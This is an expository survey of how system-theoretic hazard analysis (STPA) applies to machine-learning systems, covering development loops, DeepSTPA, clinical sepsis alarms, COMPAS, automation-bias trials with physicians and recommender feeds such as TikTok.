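Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model whose parts exchange learned lists of numbers but also output objects and road features that software can check. A separate layer in the car then validates each planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer independent. But in the 2025 description, the model that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them, so an analyst would need to know which errors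 the model and the validation layer could share. Both accounts come from Waymo, and neither gives the share of unsafe paths that the layer catches.

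## The trained model as the process that people control

An analyst can find out who built a network, what they decided, and how they would learn that a decision was wrong, even when nobody can divide the network into meaningful parts. In a diagram of these people and the trained model, the model is the controlled process. Developers control it by training and releasing it. Once it is running, operators and automatic checks can block or correct its outputs.

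### The development loop

Developers shape a learned model through many separate decisions. For example, a company might train a neural network to detect obstacles for a pavement delivery robot.

| Control action | Feedback to the developers | How it could be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the training data | Counts and samples of the recordings | They include no recordings from after dark, although the robots work at night |
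| Set the penalties for errors in training | Scores during training | They penalise a missed child no more than a needless stop |
| Choose the architecture | Accuracy and speed in tests | They choose a network that is too slow for a robot going downhill |
| Set the detection threshold | Error rates at each threshold | They raise it to prevent needless stops while robots work near a school |
| Release a version | Results of the final tests | They release it before finishing the night tests |
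| Roll back to the previous version | Incident reports | They leave a faulty version running for a week while they look for the cause |

Most of this feedback comes from tests that the developers designed. If they forgot about darkness when they collected the data, they will probably forget it in the tests too. Incident reports can reveal the gap, but only after something has gone wrong. The company can then roll back the model only if it has kept the old version and can reach every robot.

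In the past, analysts rarely drew this loop. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* searched titles and abstracts for STPA or STAMP together with terms such as "machine learning". It found 144 papers and kept 31, published between 2015 and 2023. According to its table, all 31 papers model the system in operation, and only two also model its development. Those two, from 2018 and 2020, deal with the safety and security of autonomous vehicles.

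The count is only a rough guide. The sample includes an automatic crane and a smart television, where a learned model may not matter much. The search could also miss relevant work such as *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023), which models the development process in detail but mentions neither STPA nor STAMP in its abstract. The count is also out of date. Several studies discussed below appeared later and include developers in their diagrams, and *RL-STPA* and *UniSTPA* both trace hazards back to training.

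### DeepSTPA

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* proposes DeepSTPA, which keeps the usual STPA steps but expands the control structure. The expanded structure covers data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with the developers' decisions as control actions. It also shows the model's layers as separate components.

The worked example is an automatic emergency braking system controlled by a *deep Q-network*, a network trained by reinforcement learning. For each situation s and each possible action a, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate:

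a* = argmax Q(s, a), over all actions a

This agent learns from simulated driving, so in the first stage the developer prepares an environment instead of a dataset, designing the reward and the driving scenarios. In the training stage, the developer chooses the network's architecture, decides how much the agent should explore, and sets up the *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that the agent reuses for learning. The agent is then tested in simulation or on real roads. After deployment, the ordinary operation loop applies.

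DeepSTPA also adds subtypes for commands that are unsafe when given: wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed. The published example has five unsafe control actions.

| Entry | Where it arises | Unsafe control action | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Preparing the environment | The reward function is incomplete | The developer overlooks a secondary goal |
| UCA-2 | Training | A hyperparameter (a training setting chosen in advance) is wrong | The developer makes a mistake |
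| UCA-3 | The braking component in operation | It does not provide the correct action signal | The network inside it does not provide the signal |
| UCA-4 | A convolutional layer | The kernel size or stride is too large | The layer extracts too little information |
| UCA-5 | The network's output | The highest estimated Q-value differs from the true highest value | Four causes, listed below |

Only UCA-5 gets a full set of causes and remedies:

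- The agent copes badly with new situations, so the developers should add variety to the training data.
- The agent explores too much or too little, so they should use a rule under which it mostly takes the best-known action and sometimes tries another.
- The agent needs too many examples, so they should let it replay past experience.
- The agent gets rewards too rarely, so they should add intermediate rewards.

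This is common advice for training almost any agent of this kind, and nothing in the list is specific to braking. The replay buffer is already part of the training stage.

The diagram could have led to a more specific finding. In operation, the output layer selects an action according to the exploration policy. If the developers forgot to turn exploration off before release, the system would still choose some actions at random, for example in 5% of steps. None of the five entries covers this mistake, which an analyst could record as releasing the agent with exploration still on.

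### Whether "kernel size too large" is a control action

A convolutional layer moves a small window of weights, the *kernel*, across its input. The *stride* is the distance it moves at each step. For an input of width W, a kernel of width K and a stride of S, the width of the output is

n = ⌊(W − K) / S⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. With an input 100 units wide, a kernel of 5 and a stride of 1, the output has 96 positions. Widening the kernel to 9 leaves 92, but raising the stride to 4 leaves only 24. A large stride can therefore lose a lot of detail about position. A large kernel loses very little in this way, and it has more weights with which to pick out patterns. UCA-4 treats the two as the same problem.

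More importantly, neither is a control action of the layer. The kernel size is a fixed property of the running network, and the layer never sends it to anything, so it cannot come too late or stop too soon. DeepSTPA requires every entry to name a source controller, a type, a control action and a context, but UCA-4 names no controller and gives only a vague context, "real-world scenarios".

Choosing the stride, however, is a control action of the developer. A well-formed entry might read: "The developer chooses a stride of 4 although a pedestrian at braking distance is only 3 units wide in the layer's input." The analyst could also leave the stride out of the third step and list it as a possible cause of UCA-3. Both versions keep the useful information without treating a layer as a controller.

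UCA-5 has a different problem, because a gap between the estimated and true values is not always dangerous. Suppose braking has a true value of 10 and not braking a true value of 2. If the network estimates 7 and 1, its highest estimate is 3 below the highest true value, but the car still brakes. If it estimates 9.4 and 9.6, its highest estimate is 0.4 below the highest true value, but the car does not brake. The danger is that the network ranks the actions wrongly when the car needs to brake, and limiting the size of the gap would not prevent that.

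### The comparison with ordinary STPA

The paper rates DeepSTPA and ordinary STPA on six attributes. It rates DeepSTPA as identifying hazards and their causes "comprehensively" and STPA "partially", but DeepSTPA as more costly and more difficult. DeepSTPA's inventors assigned these ratings, and the comparison includes no count of hazards or causes.

The baseline was also another team's analysis of a simpler braking system with sensors, a controller and actuators. That system had no reward function, so the analysis could not have found a badly designed one. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* acknowledges that the result is unsurprising, since a larger diagram has more control actions and so yields more unsafe ones.

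The comparison gives some reason to put developers in the diagram, but it does not show that they require a new method or that drawing the layers is worth the effort. A better test would give two teams the same learned braking system and the same number of hours, with one team using the new method and the other using ordinary STPA but free to include the developers. Jatho and colleagues show that ordinary STPA can cover developers, because they analysed development with the standard steps and changed only the fourth type of unsafe control action, from wrong duration to too much or too little.

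### Wrong targets and missing data

Jatho and colleagues studied two systems, one of which is facial recognition in US criminal investigations. They drew an operation structure and a development structure side by side, with the recognition algorithm at the bottom of both. The development team controls three processes: framing the problem and choosing data, modelling, and deployment with observation and audit. The analysis produced 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions.

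One of the team's control actions is to define measures of success that take social and ethical effects into account. Without them, the team may judge the system by overall accuracy alone. An investigator may then trust a match too much, and a judge may issue a warrant for someone who merely looks like the suspect. By the paper's calculation, even a system that is right 99.9% of the time would misidentify about 5,400 people if police used it on all 5.4 million adults in New York City.

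The second system is a risk score that many US physicians and pharmacists have to check before they prescribe or dispense drugs such as opioids. Its stated purpose is to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the model's target is to reduce *diversion*, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. These goals can conflict. A wrongly high score may leave a patient in pain unable to find a doctor, and the patient may then turn to illegal drugs and die of an overdose while the figures for diversion improve.

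Jatho and colleagues report that the first steps of STPA revealed this mismatch, which earlier researchers had needed substantial effort to find. But the earlier work was already public, so the case can't show that the team would have found it without that work. The team also had no access to either system and worked from manuals, patents, testimony and published research.

The Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space programmes, built a tool that reads managers' weekly reports about their customers. One language model picks out negative passages as possible risks. Another compares the reports, and when risks from different customers are at least 65% similar, the tool passes them to a person for review. In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) identify 13 control structures within the overall control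 structure and show two in detail.

In the first, the chief engineer's office trains managers to report bad news and receives the number and source of negative items as feedback. The hazard is that managers leave bad news out, and tuning a model cannot make it find a risk that nobody wrote down. In the second, a developer tunes the model that detects negative passages until its rate of false alarms is low enough. The analysis also sets a requirement for detecting real risks. These two requirements can conflict, because making the model less sensitive reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more real risks. An analyst who treats each requirement as its own loop could overlook this conflict.

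The team proposed over 100 remedies, many of them organisational, such as peer reviews and clearer policies. The slides give a total of 69 loss scenarios that begin with an unsafe control action, but the groups they list add up to 83. The study did not compare STPA with another method, so its claim to have "proved" STPA's usefulness is too strong.

Rismani and colleagues noted that the training data in their infection-warning case may contain features that exist only because a physician already suspected an infection. For instance, a model might learn that infants who have had a certain blood test are often infected. It would do well on past records but give no early warning, because physicians order the test only once they suspect an infection. A diagram of the ward would show the late alarm but not its cause, which is how the developers assembled the data.

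### Deadlines, missing feedback and retraining

Rismani and colleagues analysed text-to-image generators within three system boundaries, which covered the preparation of training data, the integration of the model into a product, and a filmmaker's use of the model. They interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. The lead author then spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis and found 22 unsafe control actions in data preparation, 16 in integration and 9 in the filmmaker's use. The losses considered include loss of creativity, diversity and reputation.

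As in their other cases, the boundaries depend on what people can change. The filmmaker can change the prompt and decide whether to publish an image. The interviewees said they had little insight into what the image model had learned.

In the first two stages, a responsible-AI team sets requirements and a product team builds the filters. The requirements may arrive late because the reviewers have too many requests or the product team took too long to explain what the product is for. If the launch date doesn't move, the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters. In the data stage, missing or late requirements contributed to all three hazards: poor-quality image-text pairs, harmful content and a lack of diversity.

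The analysis also found feedback missing in two places. Model developers often use a dataset that another group collected earlier, and that group never hears about the problems the developers find in it. The product team gets no feedback from the classifier that checks finished images, so it may not know when the classifier blocks harmless images or lets harmful ones through.

To find problems of this kind, analysts have to ask about timing. In the table on problem framing and data for the prescription score, Jatho and colleagues marked "too early or too late" as not applicable for each of the five decisions. But "define the objective" can come too late. If a team chooses its data first, it may settle for whatever objective the data can measure, and could end up with diversion as the target instead of overdoses.

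Retraining adds another timing problem, because safeguards may still be set for the old version. In the emergency-braking example, the brakes came on when the score passed 0.8. A retrained network might separate dangerous scenes from safe ones better than before but give lower scores overall, so that a pedestrian who used to score 0.85 now scores 0.75 and the car no longer brakes. The text-to-image analysis includes a similar case, in which teams reuse filter thresholds that may have suited a different product. The remedy is to make retraining and rechecking the thresholds a single release decision.

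### Safeguards around a running model

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* treats the model as an inherently "unreliable" module that the rest of the system must keep within limits. The controllers include input and output checks, monitoring and human oversight. The model is again a controlled process, but these controllers act on its outputs and do not change its parameters. They can therefore respond within seconds, and a company can use them with a model it bought and cannot retrain.

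An analyst could redraw the *Have Leash* aircraft this way without changing its design. The filter would go above the network. Its control action would be to replace a command, and its feedback would be the command the network proposes. This version draws attention to the filter's mistakes and away from the network's.

The paper's example is a ChatGPT assistant that recommends hiking trails. It had few safeguards beyond its written instructions and those built into ChatGPT. With help from GPT-4o, the team listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They then merged the hazards into 50, still far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas advise. The team designed controllers for only three of these: poor personalisation, the lack of a central monitoring system, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They designed none for a more serious hazard on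 the list, that the assistant recommends trails in dangerous conditions.

The four types of unsafe control action suit these safeguards well. For an output check on the trail assistant, the entries might be:

- it does not block a recommendation for a trail that is closed because of a wildfire
- it blocks a correct recommendation, so the user picks a trail without advice
- it warns the user only after they have set out
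- it stops checking halfway through a long answer

New safeguards also need their own analysis. The team's first monitoring design relied on a dashboard, but nothing ensured that an operator would check it regularly or continue to do so after many false alerts. The team therefore proposed automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false ones, and a named person to check in with the operator every month.

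The data scientists in the same diagram may upgrade the model too early because they trust the new version without checking how it works with the trail database. They may also upgrade too late because they have too much data and poor tools for analysing it. This part of the diagram belongs to the development loop, but upgrades also affect the safeguards because an output check written for one version may wrongly interpret the output of the next.

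### When and where the model acts

A diagram of developers and their model does not include the road, patient or user. The context for each unsafe action is the state of the project, such as which tests are complete, so the analysis can cover a late release but not a late command to brake. In the text-to-image case, the unsafe actions that Rismani and colleagues describe for the integration stage are all taken by the two teams. These actions account for how a bad threshold gets into the product, but not for which prompts will produce a harmful image.

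Jatho and colleagues also analysed the prescription score as a control action in patient care, and found that a missing score defaults to zero. A patient at risk of addiction then appears to be safe, and the physician may prescribe too much. An analyst could find this problem with an operation diagram, but not from any of the five development decisions in their table. The operation loop also lets an analyst ask about timing, but Jatho and colleagues marked timing as not applicable, even though a score that arrives after the pharmacist has handed over the drug is clearly too late.

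It therefore makes sense to analyse the operation loop first where possible. If the analysis shows that the delivery robot is dangerous on slopes after dark, the developers can add dark slopes to the tests that a version must pass before release. Without the analysis, a rule such as "do not release before testing is complete" doesn't define what complete testing includes.

### Whether developers control what a model learns

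It may seem wrong to call the trained model a process that developers control, because they may ask for one behaviour and get another, and can't read the parameters to find out.

A controller in STPA does not have to be obeyed every time, just as pilots do not always follow air traffic control. By the four conditions in PHASE, developers have a goal and actions they can take, but they observe the trained model only through tests and can't reliably predict how a change in the data will affect it. They are therefore controllers with poor feedback and a poor process model, which are among the weaknesses that STPA's fourth step is meant to find. Thomas's scenarios also include a process that receives the right command and responds wrongly. In the Aerospace Corporation study, Crombie and Byrne list 30 loss scenarios related to the controlled process.

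Developers also decide whether to release what training has produced. Suppose that a fraction p of training runs produces a dangerous flaw, and that the tests detect the flaw with probability d. Sound versions always pass. If the developers retrain until a version passes, the probability that the released version has the flaw is

P = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 20%, tests that detect nine flaws in ten reduce the probability that a released model is flawed to 2.4%, while tests that detect half reduce it only to 11%. The better tests make a flawed release about eight times less likely, even though the developers have not influenced what any single run learns.

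This calculation assumes that each run is independent and that the tests stay equally good. If the developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes the same tests, the remaining flaws will increasingly be ones that these tests can't detect. When d is zero, P equals p and testing before release gives no protection. The objection is right about such flaws, and developers have to guard against them with safeguards that work whatever the model has learned, such as a speed limit on the robot that the network cannot override.

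The objection also affects how analysts should write requirements. "The network must learn to recognise children in the dark" describes a hoped-for result of training, which nobody can carry out directly. With "The developers must not release a version that misses more than one child in 10,000 encounters after dark", the developers have a decision to make and a measurement to base it on. They can also estimate how much testing they need. Even if a version missed no children, they would need about 30,000 independent test encounters to be 95% confident that it met the limit.

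## Decision support as information for a human controller

Many learned models advise a person, who then decides what to do. For example, a hospital's model may warn a physician about a patient, or a court's model may estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. An analyst would normally draw such a model as an *information source*, which informs a controller but controls nothing itself. Like a perception network, it can cause an unsafe command only by affecting what the controller believes. But unlike braking software, which always applies the same rule to an estimate, a physician may accept, question or ignore a warning.

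### A sepsis alarm for premature babies

The infection-warning case by Rismani and colleagues concerns late-onset sepsis, a severe infection that premature babies can catch from their surroundings after the first week of life. Its signs resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often detect it only at an advanced stage, so physicians tend to prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, which has side effects. A Dutch hospital is developing a linear regression model to estimate an infant's risk before a physician would suspect sepsis. The model runs in *shadow mode*, in which clinicians don't use its predictions for diagnosis, so the team had to analyse simulated clinical use.

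The main losses are death or injury of an infant, lost time, damage to the physician's reputation, and lost privacy. The three hazards listed are that the physician misunderstands the model's output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late. Under the *Handbook*'s rules, the misunderstanding is a cause, not a hazard, because it harms an infant only if it leads to wrong or late treatment.

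The team found twelve unsafe control actions, under three control actions.

| Control action | How it could be unsafe |
|---|---|
| The physician orders a blood culture | Not ordered when needed, ordered unnecessarily, too early or too late |
| The physician diagnoses and prescribes | No treatment for an infant with sepsis, treatment based on a misinterpretation, too early or too late |
| The warning system raises an alarm | No alarm at high risk, a false alarm, a late alarm or too many alarms |

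The alarm is a control action only when physicians have to use it, so the published list of twelve fits the mandatory version. However, Rismani and colleagues describe the model as a tool whose users make the final decision.

When use of the alarm is optional, the alarm is feedback, and its faults still appear in the fourth step. If no alarm sounds, the physician may assume that the infant is at low risk. If too many sound, clinicians may ignore them or switch them off. An alarm may also give no guidance on what to do next. The analyst can find much the same faults in both versions, but the requirements may differ. The finding "The system raises the alarm too late" leads directly to a deadline for the alarm. The finding "The physician orders the test too late because no alarm sounded" could lead to the same deadline, or only to training that tells physicians not to rely on the alarm.

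The danger depends on whether physicians are required to act on the alarm. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of 1,000 infants are developing sepsis, and that the alarm sounds for 80% of them and for 10% of the others. It sounds 107 times, and 99 of those alarms are false. If physicians must treat after every alarm, 99 infants get antibiotics they don't need. If physicians may decline, and have learned that about 12 in 13 alarms are false, they may dismiss some of the eight correct ones.

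### COMPAS and the judge

The worked example in PHASE's guideline is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The losses are justice, privacy, the developer's reputation and the judge's credibility. When COMPAS is used in court, the judge is the controller, the platform is the controlled process, and entering data is the control action.

The example has two unsafe control actions, in which the judge enters incorrect information or leaves out key information. It marks timing and duration as not applicable. In the loss scenarios, the judge does not know what data the platform needs, the platform has no way to enter some of the data, or it returns a score without feedback on data quality.

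These problems matter, but the example leaves out the judge's decision about the defendant. Even if the data is entered correctly, a judge can cause an injustice by misreading the score. Two of the three hazards in this part of the example are that the judge misunderstands or misuses the prediction, but neither unsafe control action leads to them.

The next table gives two invented versions of a hearing at which a judge decides whether to detain a defendant before trial. In one, COMPAS is an information source and the judge is free to decide. In the other, COMPAS is a controller, because a court rule requires the judge to detain anyone with a high score and release everyone else.

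| Type | COMPAS as information source | COMPAS as controller |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The judge does not detain a defendant who is threatening a witness | COMPAS does not give a high score to a defendant who is threatening a witness |
| Given | The judge detains a defendant who would have returned to court and committed no offence | COMPAS gives a high score to a defendant who would have returned to court and committed no offence |
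| Too early or too late | The judge orders detention after the defendant has attacked the witness | COMPAS gives a high score after the judge has released the defendant |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The judge keeps the defendant in jail after the case has collapsed | The high score remains in force after the case has collapsed |

In both versions, data entry becomes an input instead of a control action. The two original entries reappear in the fourth step as reasons for a wrong score. In their place, the analyst gets four entries about detention, where the injustice would occur.

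If COMPAS is treated as an information source, the analyst has to explain why the judge made a bad decision. The score may have been wrong, or the judge may have taken "high risk of missing a court date" to mean "dangerous". If COMPAS is treated as a controller, that misreading no longer matters, because the judge must follow the score however they interpret it. The analyst instead has to ask why COMPAS would give a high score and what counts as high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI advice to judges, note that such tools produce a probability, which someone has to convert into a category such as "high risk". They call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. When judges must follow the score, whoever sets the threshold also decides how many people go to jail.

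If the rule allows the judge to depart from the score by giving written reasons, departing from the score is one of the judge's own control actions. Not departing from a high score could be unsafe if the score is based on another person's criminal record. An analyst who treated the judge only as someone who carries out the rule would miss this.

### The test of real authority

Rismani and colleagues determine the alarm's role by whether the physician may or must use it. But "must use" could mean that a hospital requires physicians to read every alarm and record a response, or that it requires them to order a blood culture whenever an alarm sounds. The physician still decides what to do under the first rule, so only the second makes the alarm a command.

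The written rule also may not describe what happens on the ward, so an analyst should ask about working conditions as well to find out whether a physician has real authority.

One condition is that the team has time to consider each alarm. If it gets 107 alarms in a day and needs five minutes for each, it needs almost nine hours. A team without that much time will have to accept or dismiss many alarms without reading them.

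The physician also needs evidence besides the alarm. The sepsis model is meant to warn of sepsis before clinical signs appear, so an examination or a laboratory test may not show anything yet. A physician who is free to reject the alarm may therefore have no grounds for doing so.

Judges often have information that a risk-assessment tool lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X) and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). X is the recorded data, such as age and criminal history. U is information available only to the judge, such as signs of remorse, and ε is noise, such as the effect of fatigue. A judge has good reason to depart from the tool's prediction if U is informative, but may also depart from it because of ε.

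The analyst should also ask what happens to people who don't follow the system's advice. A physician who ignores a correct alarm may lose their reputation, while one who gives unnecessary antibiotics after a false alarm can cite the alarm as justification. If a hospital investigates only ignored alarms, physicians have a strong incentive to follow all of them.

These questions concern what people are able to do. To measure what they actually do, researchers can record a person's answer before and after the advice and calculate two rates:

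- how often people switch to the advice when they were wrong and it was right
- how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the advice was wrong

Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Ideally, both rates would be high.

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

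| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the advice | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Overall, the physicians treated the advice as input to their own decisions. But when the sources seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians abandoned a correct one in about two out of three cases. The tool therefore came much closer to controlling the decision in some cases than in others.

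The study does not establish that the citations caused this. Physicians judged the support themselves, so those who already found a wrong answer convincing may have rated its sources more favourably. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. Because each physician had to answer before seeing the advice, the study may underestimate reliance in settings where the advice comes first.

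A randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 gives stronger evidence that wrong advice causes errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations. The others could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three cases.

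The mean score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with advice that included the planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points.

These physicians met the test of real authority over their decisions. They had more than 12 minutes per case, could use other diagnostic resources, and did not have to consult the advice, although about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Formal freedom, time and training were therefore not enough to protect their decisions from wrong advice.

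The trial has limits. Errors in half of the cases are probably far more than a hospital would tolerate. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. And the cases were fictitious, so physicians could not examine the patients.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial. In it, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three cases again contained errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light that rated each recommendation by averaging the assessments of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In a control structure, the traffic light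 is another information source and needs its own analysis. The physicians may have thought harder about the doubtful cases, or they may just have followed the light. If they just followed it, they would also accept an error that all the models share, because the light would be green.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment deliberately misled the radiologists about the tool's reliability,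 and a real tool could create the same false impression by performing well in its first weeks.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, found a smaller effect. Incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points.

Clinicians can also make too little use of good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. It also cites meta-analyses published in 2026 that found an average benefit on several diagnostic measures, with large differences between studies and substantial risks of bias. A serious hazard can remain even when average results improve, because in a worst-case analysis the errors that the dermatology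 physicians corrected do not make up for the correct answers they abandoned.

### Recruiters, lenders and judges

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, provides the best evidence on biased advice outside medicine. In a 2023 experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. Those advised by the generic model were told that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

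The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. An analyst could record the missing guidance as a flaw in the control structure. However, participants' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, so they had a financial reason to follow whatever seemed to predict performance.

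The European Commission's accounts of this experiment differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow advice from an unfair system as from a fair one. These findings are compatible because overseers could have followed both systems at the same low rate. The experiment therefore shows that the professionals did not distinguish well between good and bad advice, but it does not show that they deferred to it.

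Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override risk scores, and conclude that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes two of the field studies. In Virginia, higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. In a randomised trial of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions.

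This evidence supports drawing a risk score as information in those courts. It doesn't show that the judges' overrides were good decisions, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note there is little evidence on when overrides help. People may also act differently after a full rollout than they did in a trial. The model in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assumes, without measuring it, that a judge follows recommendations more when a larger share of cases have one. If real judges behave this way, a trial that provides scores in only some cases will underestimate the scores' influence once every case has one.

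An analyst can't infer a tool's role from its type, or from how people in another profession respond to a similar tool. Local records of how often people override the tool's advice, and in which cases, are better evidence. But a low override rate may mean either that people defer to the tool or that its advice is usually right.

### When information settles the decision

An analyst who draws the model as an information source focuses on what the person believes. The analyst asks what happens if the advice is missing, late or misread, and whether the person knows what the tool can and cannot do. For example, silence from the sepsis alarm could mean that the infant is at low risk, that a sensor has come loose, or that the system is down. A physician who can't tell these apart may wait when they should order a test. The analyst therefore requires the system to show when it has no current estimate.

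Rismani and colleagues add that testing the model alone would not reveal this kind of hazard. The alarm could pass an accuracy audit even if clinicians trust it too much or misread it.

But treating the score as information for the physician can hide the fact that it determines treatment in practice. The analysis then attributes every unsafe control action to the physician, so the constraints require the physician to check the infant, question the alarm and avoid relying on it too much. If physicians order treatment after nearly every alarm, these constraints will change little. The hospital would do better to set limits on the alarm itself, such as a maximum rate of false alarms and a required clinical review before anyone changes the threshold.

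When the evidence about authority is mixed, the analyst can apply the four types of unsafe control action to the alarm as well as to the physician's decisions. This adds four prompts to the analysis, a small burden compared with discovering after release that a supposedly advisory score has been determining who gets treatment.

### Whether calling advice control excuses the human

If a diagram shows an alarm's advice as control, a physician who prescribed antibiotics needlessly might use it to argue that the alarm was in charge. Critics could reasonably worry that drawing advice this way encourages the excuse, and that people who expect to have an excuse will check less carefully.

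However, the physician remains a controller even when the alarm is treated as one, because the alarm constrains the physician, who still controls the infant's treatment. When tracing harm, Rismani and colleagues similarly note that a misdiagnosis may originate in the training data, the model or a clinician's misunderstanding of the alarm, and that several of these can contribute at once. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB likewise criticised both the operator and Uber.

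Treating the physician as the only controller can also be unfair. If the hospital allows 30 seconds per alarm and reprimands anyone who ignores one, a requirement to "consider each alarm carefully" makes the physician answerable for something they can't do. The hospital, which set those conditions, has no requirement to meet.

The objection does apply to a diagram that removes the physician's decision. As long as physicians can decline to act on an alarm, declining should remain a control action in the diagram, with its own unsafe cases and constraints. The constraints might require the physician to examine the infant before prescribing, and the hospital to provide time for the examination and accept a documented decision not to treat.

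## Recommender systems as controllers of users

*Recommender systems* select and order the videos, posts, news or products that each user sees. A video app, for example, chooses a video, measures how long the user watches it, and uses the measurement to choose the next one. Several researchers draw such a system as a controller, with the user as the controlled process. An analyst could also draw it as an information source, like a sepsis alarm, although a user scrolling through videos has no specific case to decide, unlike a physician who can examine the infant before acting on the alarm.

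### The loop between ranker and user

The learned part of a recommender system is usually a *ranker*, which scores items for each user. As De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca explain in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), the ranker estimates a score s(u, i, c) for user u, item i and context c, such as the time of day. The score might be the probability of a click. The app then shows the items with the highest scores. In STPA's terms:

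- The control action is showing an item at a certain position in the feed.
- The feedback consists of clicks, viewing time, likes and purchases.
- The process model is the ranker's prediction of how the user will engage with each item.
- The goal is usually to get as much engagement as possible.

This process model predicts what the user will do next, but not how the recommended item might change the user. De Pasquale and colleagues note that developers have not traditionally designed recommenders as controllers of something that changes in response to their recommendations.

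Leqi and Dean (2022), in *Engineering a Safer Recommender System*, check this loop against four conditions for a controller, much like those in PHASE: a goal, actions, a process model and observations. A car's autopilot meets them fairly easily. A feed has a clear goal, such as getting a click, but a safety constraint like "do not make the user more depressed" refers to a state the ranker can't observe.

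Leqi and Dean then trace three failures to different parts of the loop. In 2018 Facebook gave priority to posts with long comments, hoping for healthier conversations, but toxicity later increased, according to its internal reports. Leqi and Dean blame the process model, because Facebook did not foresee that the change would reward anger. On YouTube Kids, the feedback was inadequate, since young children may keep watching a disturbing video without reporting it. Facebook also showed job and housing adverts unequally by race and gender, partly because its goal of reaching people likely to click conflicted with the law.

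Leqi and Dean base their analysis on news coverage and call it preliminary. They sort known failures by cause but do not list unsafe control actions, so they apply the ideas of STAMP without carrying out STPA.

### An STPA of TikTok

Full STPA studies of feeds seem to be rare. One is Tran's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Understanding unreflective habit formation on TikTok as a system safety problem* (2025), which goes through all four steps and draws on interviews with 12 female university students in Hue, Vietnam. The losses it identifies are time, the ability to concentrate, and openness to other ways of living, which may shrink when a feed keeps showing the same kind of person.

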